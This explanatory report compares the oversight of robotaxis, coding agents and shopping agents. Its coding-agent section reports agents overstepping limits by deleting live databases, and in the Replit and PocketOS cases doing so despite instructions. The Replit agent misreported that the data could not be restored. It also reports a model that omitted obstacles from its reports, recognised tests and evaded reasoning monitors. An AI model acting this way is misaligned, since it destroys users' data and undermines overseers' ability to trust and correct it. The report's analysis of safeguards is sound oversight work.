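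On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It found that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country.

The fines came later and were small for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in total: $112,500 to the Commission, $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report, and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Losing its driverless permits harmed the business far more. Cruise never got them back, and by the end of 2024 General Motors had stopped funding the robotaxi service.

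It is hard to know whether Cruise would have kept its permits if someone had told the DMV about the dragging. A human driver caused the first impact, and Cruise could have fixed the software that made the car pull over. But the DMV relied on Cruise for most of its information about the cars, so it had good reason to stop all driverless operation once it no longer trusted the company.

### The rules of April 2026

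The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They require companies to complete each stage of testing before starting the next and set minimum test distances for the first time.

| Test miles on public roads | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles (over 10,000 pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Without a driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Before certain changes to a deployment permit | 25,000 | 250,000 |

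California used to ban driverless heavy trucks. A truck company may now drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles in each phase outside the state. Covington reports that the Teamsters, a union representing many truck drivers, have vowed to challenge the rules in court.

Companies must also submit a description of their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe enough for the stated use. It must cover hardware and software failures, situations the system may handle badly even when nothing is broken, risks specific to machine learning, cybersecurity, and daily operations. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The company must explain how its evidence supports the argument, but doesn't have to submit all the evidence. Covington adds that the DMV must find no "unreasonable risk" before it grants a deployment permit, and that the rules don't define the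 phrase.

The 25,000-mile requirement applies when a company wants to change its permit in one of seven ways, such as adding an area, a type of road or a different vehicle. Updating the driving software isn't one of them. Waymo can therefore replace the software that makes every driving decision without repeating the test miles, but has to apply again to extend its operating hours. This is practical, since companies update their software often and sometimes need to fix a safety problem quickly. It also means that the test miles may have been driven with software no longer in use.

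The California DMV also changed what companies must report. Test fleets used to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the system switched off or the safety driver took over. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says these reports gave little insight into safety because they counted precautionary and routine interventions. Companies will instead report system failures, hard braking during tests, and driverless cars that stop in traffic and need a person to move them.

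When the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in traffic for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Companies must now answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an area within two minutes of an official's order.

Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 hours if the officer considers the driving dangerous. The notice carries no set penalty. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company, and that what matters is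 what happens afterwards. A bigger weakness is that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV relies on the company to pass on complaints about itself, which seems unwise after Cruise.

The California DMV's most important new power is to restrict a permit without suspending it. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists possible limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The DMV can also shorten operating hours or require a safety driver in the car again. It must normally give 30 days' notice but can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company can then ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

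### What 50,000 miles can show

About 40,000 Americans die in crashes each year, according to the Assembly's paper, and Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so there are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the 3/*n* rule, if cars drive *n* miles without a death, the highest plausible death rate is 3/*n* per mile.

| Miles without a death | 95% upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles |
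|---|---|
| 50,000 (one phase, light vehicle) | 6,000 |
| 100,000 (both phases, light vehicle) | 3,000 |
| 1 million (both phases, heavy vehicle) | 300 |
| 250 million | 1.2 |

A company that completes 50,000 miles without a death has shown only that its cars are less than about 5,000 times as deadly as the average human driver. A car 100 times as deadly as the average would still have a 94% chance of completing those miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, written for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used a similar calculation to estimate that a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars matched the human rate of the time. Driving that far would take 100 cars more than 12 years around the clock.

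The 50,000-mile threshold is more useful for catching common problems. If a car never stalls in traffic over that distance, it probably stalls less than once every 17,000 miles, a longer distance than most Americans drive in a year. The miles also give the company practice in handling and reporting incidents while the fleet is still small. The DMV looks at the failures that occurred during testing, but the rules set no maximum number, so the DMV would have to judge whether a company that completed the miles had failed too often.

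It makes sense to treat the threshold as a requirement for moving to the next stage. Only a large fleet can drive enough miles to measure rare crashes, so California has to let companies deploy their cars before anyone can know the death rate. That makes it especially important to measure crashes after deployment and to be able to restrict a permit quickly.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

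The best-known studies of Waymo's crash rate have found large reductions compared with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving without a safety driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Its estimates of human crash rates in the same places come from police records and traffic data, adjusted for where Waymo drives in each city and for minor injuries that people don't report to the police.

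| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% |
| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 92% |
| Crashes that injured a cyclist | 82% |
| Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% |

The last figure is less certain than the others because serious crashes are rare. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo now claims similar figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

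*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine liability claims for property damage and two for injuries. At the rate of human drivers in the same areas, it would have had about 78 and 26. Insurance claims can include crashes that were never reported to the police, as long as someone sought compensation.

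Waymo employees wrote the first study and co-wrote the second with the insurer Swiss Re, which is a good reason to want independent replication. But companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the number of crashes more easily than the human benchmark.

Another common criticism is that the average human driver is an easy standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without automatic braking. The insurance study partly addressed this by comparing Waymo with only recent models of human-driven cars, and still found reductions of 86% in property claims and 90% in injury claims. Neither study shows how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

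Liability claims can also miss crashes that a driverless car helps to cause. If the car brakes hard for no good reason and the car behind hits it, the driver behind is often legally at fault. The Assembly's paper cites a study in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022. The police-record comparison is better on this point because it counts crashes regardless of fault.

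These objections probably don't overturn the finding that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets, because the reductions are so large. But the cars haven't driven far enough to show whether they also cause fewer deaths. By the Assembly's count, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025. Average human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths over that distance, and would have almost an even chance of causing none.

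The two studies also end before November 2025, when Waymo first offered freeway rides to the public. A low injury rate on city streets is weak evidence about how the cars handle a closed freeway lane at 65 miles per hour.

### Waymo loses the freeways

In April 2026 Waymo's safety committee began reviewing six incidents in which its cars had failed to recognise freeway closures. Five of the incidents happened on a single day. More cars drove into construction zones on 18 May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami.

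In June it recalled all 3,871 cars that used its fifth-generation driving system, in order to update their software. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the recall notice, which gives two causes: the system sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A car could thus swerve away from a nearby truck and into a lane where people were working. NHTSA cited 13 cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May. It was the sixth recall of Waymo's cars, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

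Waymo's freeway rides resumed in late July (Holt, *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, 2026). On 27 October, Lambert reported a large expansion of Waymo's coverage that included Los Angeles, San Diego and the Bay Area (*Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

Nine days later, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

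On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The department found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment. A DMV spokesperson told KQED in *'Hazard to Public Safety'* that these incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions in response to the incidents of 18 May.

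The public learned of the order on 17 November. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the company had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo said the California incidents involved no collisions or injuries, according to *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (Claims Journal, 2026). A study of injury crashes would therefore have missed the problem that led to the ban.

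Before its cars can return to California freeways, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they will meet within their operating limits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV has given no timetable, and by early December there was no public sign that it had lifted the ban.

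The DMV has not announced how much evidence it will require. Ordinary freeway miles would provide little, since most of them contain no construction. If the DMV wanted to be 95% confident that a car would wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 10,000 closures, Waymo would need 30,000 closures without a mistake, by the 3/*n* rule. Waymo could stage or simulate many of them, but the DMV would have to believe that they resembled real ones. Waymo's earlier fix, made before July, seemed good enough for it to resume service, but lasted about three months.

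### What a narrow restriction can do

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | A dragged pedestrian and misleading information | Repeated entries into construction zones |
| Injuries in the incidents | One person, seriously | None reported |
| Time from incident to order | 22 days | 6 days |
| What the DMV withdrew | All driverless operation | Driverless operation on freeways |
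| What the company could still do | Test with a safety driver | Carry passengers on other roads and test on freeways with a person at the wheel |
| Result | Driverless permits never restored | Restriction apparently still in force in early December |

Regulators can use a narrow restriction earlier because it does less damage if they are wrong. The DMV restricted Waymo before anyone got hurt. Before 2026, it had suspended or revoked the permits of only two companies, Cruise and the smaller Pony.ai. Under the current rules, it could have ordered Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023.

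Unlike a full suspension, a restriction also lets the company keep collecting evidence from driverless rides. Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on surface streets across its markets, and tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. After its full suspension, Cruise had to gather new evidence from supervised tests alone and had no income from driverless rides.

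If Waymo's injury figures are roughly right, banning it from every road would also make passengers less safe, because they would switch to cars that crash more often. The freeway ban probably does the same on a smaller scale, since it makes some trips longer and some riders will presumably choose a human driver instead.

But a narrow restriction works only if the regulator has correctly identified the danger. City streets also have construction zones, and the DMV evidently judged that Waymo's cars handle them well enough or that lower speeds make mistakes less dangerous. If the underlying fault is a general failure to notice temporary road changes, a freeway ban would remove only the most dangerous cases.

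A limit would also have been a poor response to Cruise's misleading account of the crash. To choose a sensible limit, the DMV needs accurate information about where the cars fail, and most of it comes from the company. The 2026 rules therefore still allow an immediate suspension when a company misrepresents safety information.

### Who pays after a crash

Before a company deploys driverless cars, California requires it to prove that it can pay for the harm they cause. State law sets the amount at $5 million, which the company can cover with insurance, a bond or its own funds. To be compensated, an injured person generally still has to show that somebody was negligent or that the product was defective.

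The defendant in a robotaxi claim is usually obvious. Waymo, for example, supplies the driving system and runs the service, and the passenger has no control over the driving. A claim can also cost the company more than any fine. Cruise reportedly paid $8 million to $12 million to the pedestrian one of its cars dragged, about four to six times the combined penalties from regulators and prosecutors.

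Liability for a crash is harder to settle when the car is privately owned. California law treats the person in the driver's seat as the operator of a self-driving car, or, if the seat is empty, whoever switched the system on. The owner must also carry ordinary insurance. If a car driving itself on a motorway hits a stopped vehicle while its owner is reading, the owner could blame the software, and the manufacturer could argue that the car had signalled the owner to take over. The injured person might have to sue both and wait for a court to decide.

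Britain has tried to settle in advance who is responsible when a car drives itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the system is on. Someone reading at the wheel, for example, would not face a charge of careless driving. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and must take over when the car gives a proper warning. If a car needs nobody in the seat, a licensed operator has to oversee it.

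A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. When an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. This is an advantage over California, because insurers can afford experts and a long dispute more easily than most injured people can.

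The 2024 Act also requires safety principles under which self-driving cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is clearer than California's "unreasonable risk" and harder to meet than the average-driver benchmark in the Waymo studies. A company still could not show before deployment that its cars meet the standard for deaths, for the same reason that 50,000 miles are not enough.

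Britain would treat a case like Cruise's more severely. The Act makes it a crime for an authorised company to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they ask for, and senior managers can be personally liable. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027, so British courts have yet to decide when responsibility passes from the company back to the person in the seat.

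## Coding agents with access to live systems

A company's staff or a single user decides whether an AI agent may change the company's live computer systems, often by changing one setting. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can stop approving each action by pressing Shift+Tab. No regulator makes this decision, whereas California requires 50,000 miles with a safety driver before a self-driving car may drive without one.

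A coding agent writes software and runs commands on a computer. It needs to run commands to test its work, but the same ability lets it delete a customer database. The company that builds the agent also helps control how much authority it gets, by setting the defaults and choosing which models to release.

### How an agent inherits access

A coding agent normally runs under the account of the person who starts it. Suppose an engineer at a small company opens one on her laptop to fix a bug. She is logged in to the company's code, cloud provider and database, and a few of her files contain access tokens, the long passwords that programs use to identify themselves. The agent's commands carry her identity, so these systems treat them as hers. The agent can delete the database because she can, even though nobody considered whether it should be able to.

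Companies often give engineers more access than they need, usually with little harm. An engineer fixing a bug has no reason to search old files for another system's password, but an agent that runs into an error may do so. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which an agent failed to log in partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In other incidents, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and one tried to restructure a production database, which serves real users.

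Anthropic calls it "overeager" behaviour when an agent working on a user's problem takes steps the user would not have approved. An old token in a forgotten file therefore becomes more dangerous once an agent is introduced, even though nobody's permissions have changed.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. At the time, Replit apps used the same database for testing and live use, so the agent had access to real records from the start, which Lemkin had not realised.

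Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, the instructions to the agent included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes and deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. He recovered it manually, Fortune (2025) reported.

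The app was a demo, but the data was real. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* puts Lemkin's loss at about 100 hours of work. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive promised a refund.

Within days, Replit began to give apps separate databases for development and live use. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. The agent can still redesign the development database, and those changes reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any change that could remove data, and the user must approve it first. Replit also promised a planning mode, in which the agent can discuss the app but not alter it. Lemkin doubted that this mode would enforce a real code freeze. Separating the databases is a stronger safeguard than the planning mode because it removes the permission the agent misused.

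### Kiro, December 2025

The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about what caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which draws on four people familiar with the matter. In that account, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. AWS would normally require a second person's approval, but these engineers did not need it.

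In its reply, Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls", not AI. The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argues that any other tool, or a command typed by hand, could have caused the same problem. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the outage. It also says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default. If so, an engineer either approved the deletion or had already told Kiro not to ask.

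Both accounts could be true. Kiro apparently chose a destructive fix, and the engineer's permissions allowed it. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the environment too. But few engineers would repair a spending dashboard that way, so without an agent the extra permission might have gone unused for years.

Afterwards Amazon introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents. If a colleague approves an engineer's access and the engineer then starts an agent, nobody has reviewed what the agent does with that access.

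The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon first told the newspaper that the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", but later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements could both be true if only an internal system failed.

Several later outages at Amazon are often grouped with this one, but none is confirmed to have been caused by an agent's own actions. Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week of March 2026, including one that locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, but somebody removed the reference before the meeting that discussed it. In a second statement, Amazon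 says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Accounts also differ on what Amazon then required of its engineers. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. According to NDTV, Business Insider reported from internal documents that Amazon was adding temporary "controlled friction" to about 335 critical retail systems. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* adds that two people had to review each code change. Amazon's denial could be accurate if that rule covered all changes, with or without AI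 assistance. Amazon has confirmed only one new review requirement, the one for production access.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (date confirmed by the AI Incident Database), a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder reported the next day that the agent had destroyed the company's production data (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

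When a login credential didn't match, the agent looked for another and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it also gave full control over PocketOS's account at Railway, the company that hosted its data. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

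The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane published the agent's written "confession", which lists the rules it broke. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but this one suggests that the agent had received the rules and that they were not enough to stop it.

Railway stored the volume's backups with the volume, so the backups seemed to be gone too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

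On Sunday, Railway's chief executive contacted Crane, and the company restored the data within 30 minutes, according to Good Morning America. Railway keeps a second set of backups at another site in case of disaster, Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The data had been recoverable all along, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, nobody at Railway had been able to tell Crane so.

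Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained the difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the same 48-hour delay to API deletions and announced the change in its *Changelog #0288* (2026).

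PocketOS had granted a permission that it did not know existed. Crane complained that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or project, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

PocketOS and its customers bore the immediate loss. Crane contacted a lawyer, but a claim could have been complicated because Cursor, Anthropic and Railway each supplied part of the system, and any of them could have pointed to the token that PocketOS had left in a file. California requires companies to set aside $5 million before they deploy driverless cars, but there is no equivalent requirement for coding agents.

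### How users hand over authority

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the best data on how much authority people give coding agents. It covers Claude Code and agents that Anthropic's customers have built on its models.

| Claude Code users | Newer | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without any manual approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
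| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, with beginners approving each step and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges another possible explanation, that experienced users give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Interrupting is also too slow for some mistakes, and a person watching the PocketOS agent could not have been expected to stop it in nine seconds.

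The median turn of unattended work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was steady and did not jump when new models came out, so users' growing trust and ambition probably contributed to it, along with better models. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

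This is a kind of staged expansion, but with no required test between stages. Users rely on their own experience, which can't reveal much about rare disasters. By the 3/*n* rule, 750 sessions without a disaster show only that disasters happen in fewer than about 1 in 250 sessions. Someone who runs five sessions every working day would get through 250 in ten weeks.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers had built, and the results were fairly reassuring. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still nearly 8,000 actions. About 80% of all the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

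These figures come from a single company, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. Claude itself classified the actions, one at a time. It often could not tell a real action from a test, and Anthropic found that it tended to overstate human involvement. Reversibility can be especially hard to judge from a command alone. Until late April, for example, a Railway volume deleted on the website could be restored, but not one deleted through the API.

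Newer figures suggest that many users had stopped approving actions by the middle of 2026. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users had either tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### When people stop reading the prompts

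Claude Code's users accept 97% of its permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Slipping known errors in among the prompts, as the first section suggested, would better test whether users check what they approve.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a clearly dangerous command while working on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, one approval prompt showed the dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

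Engineers protecting their own company's database would probably catch more dangerous commands than testers with nothing to lose. But even if they caught twice as many, they would still approve almost three-quarters of the dangerous commands. In the first section's example, where reviewers caught 80% of failures, prior approval was justified if the failure rate was at least 1 in 4,000. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, approval would prevent far fewer failures, so the failure rate would have to be at least 1 in 680 to justify it.

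In auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for the prompts, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions before they happen. Reading files and editing the project's own code need no check, since the user can easily undo those edits. For most other actions, the checking model receives the user's instructions and the proposed command, but not the agent's reasoning, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. If it blocks an action, the agent has to find another way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

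The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that the check would have allowed. The difference is large, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in promoting its own product.

The check did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

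Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for different work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used the results to cut the check's miss rate on those cases from 12% to 7%.

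Auto mode began as a research preview for customers on Anthropic's Team plan. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its Claude apps. Large organisations had to opt in at first, and their administrators can turn it off. This rollout comes closer to staged expansion than anything individual users do, because Anthropic tested the check between stages. But because auto mode became the default, many people gave an agent more authority by leaving a setting unchanged. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

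### OpenAI holds back a model

The company that trains a model can withhold it from everyone, while employers can restrict an agent only within their own systems. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

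The second problem is especially serious for an agent with inherited permissions. The PocketOS agent had a task in staging and caused damage by going beyond that task. A model that exceeds its task more often would make every forgotten token more dangerous, and customers might not find out until something went wrong.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that it scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The omissions matter because anyone who checks an agent's work afterwards relies partly on the agent's own report. Lemkin,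 for example, nearly gave up on recoverable data because an agent's report was wrong.

OpenAI's system card, its technical report on the model, says the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026). A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also get good scores, so the scores are weaker evidence that the model will behave well in real use.

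OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, which is some evidence that the company takes these requirements seriously. But OpenAI sets the requirements itself and could relax them if a competitor pulled ahead.

### What the safeguards cost

Replit's and PocketOS's agents both did things they had been instructed not to do. Safeguards that limit what an agent can access, or make its mistakes easier to undo, are more dependable than instructions.

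A token that could manage only web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Such a limit is roughly like a bank's spending cap on an agent that handles money. It also makes authority easy to withdraw, because an employer can cancel one token without disturbing other work. But setting up each token takes time, and the agent will sometimes lack access that it needs, so people in a hurry will be tempted to create one token that gives access to everything. In Anthropic's February study, requests for missing credentials or access accounted for 12% of the times Claude Code stopped by itself.

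Giving an agent a narrow token also fails if the agent can reach a broader one. The PocketOS agent searched for another credential because its first one did not work. A company can prevent such searches by running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer with no access to the user's other files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because somebody must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. In another engineering article, Anthropic reports that it has put most of its effort into this kind of containment, and that many of its most surprising security failures happened there.

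Separate test and live systems would have protected Lemkin's data, but they slow down people who are still building. In the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user called the separation "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Others suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would again put live data within the agent's reach. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but its agent could still reach the live system because the token worked in both, so each system needs its own credentials.

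Backups require storage and, more importantly, time to practise restoring them. PocketOS would have learned from one rehearsal that it had no recent backup outside the volume. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletion requires fewer resources and no work from the user, although data that a customer wants gone will remain for two more days. Neither safeguard helps if an agent publishes confidential files, since nobody can reliably take back a copy that a stranger has downloaded.

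The last safeguard is to have a second person approve destructive changes. This can take a lot of staff time if it covers too many actions. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* pointed out that the senior sign-off reported at Amazon would add work for teams that had already lost many colleagues to layoffs. But approvals could be rare if only irreversible actions needed them. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day and 0.8% were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a colleague could review those eight for five minutes each in 40 minutes. Reading all 1,000 for 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours, and few people would still be attentive by the end.

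People also seem to take more care over larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some plan rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that users read the plans.

Crane argues that an agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself, and suggests sending it by text message or email. Email would be a poor choice if the agent runs on a laptop logged in to the approver's inbox, because the agent would also have access to the inbox.

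## Banks and payments: agents that handle money

In September 2026, Meta released Muse and OpenAI released Dots, personal agents that can help with shopping. A user can ask an agent to find a birthday present, then close the app while it compares shops. The agent can fill a basket by itself, but OpenAI requires the user to approve every purchase before the agent can pay, and Meta requires the same in its UK version.

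One person can set a coding agent to work on a live system, but the shop, the card network or the bank that issued the card can each refuse an agent's purchase.

### What Dots and Muse may buy

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Meta released Muse | Users in the US and Canada |
| September | OpenAI released Dots | ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who pay from $100 a month |
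| 13 November | Dots could pay through ChatGPT Wallet | US Pro subscribers aged 18 or over with an eligible card |
| November | Muse reached the UK, with shopping | Adults |
| 2 December | OpenAI opened Dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan | Subscribers worldwide, with Wallet only in the US |

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that more than 10 million people had set up Meta's Muse within six weeks. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. OpenAI has been more hesitant about shopping. It launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

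To buy something through a Dot, the user first adds a card to ChatGPT Wallet. The Dot prepares an order, and the user checks the items, total and card, then approves with a fingerprint, face scan or something similar. The card network then creates a temporary number, called a token, which the shop can charge like an ordinary card. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026).

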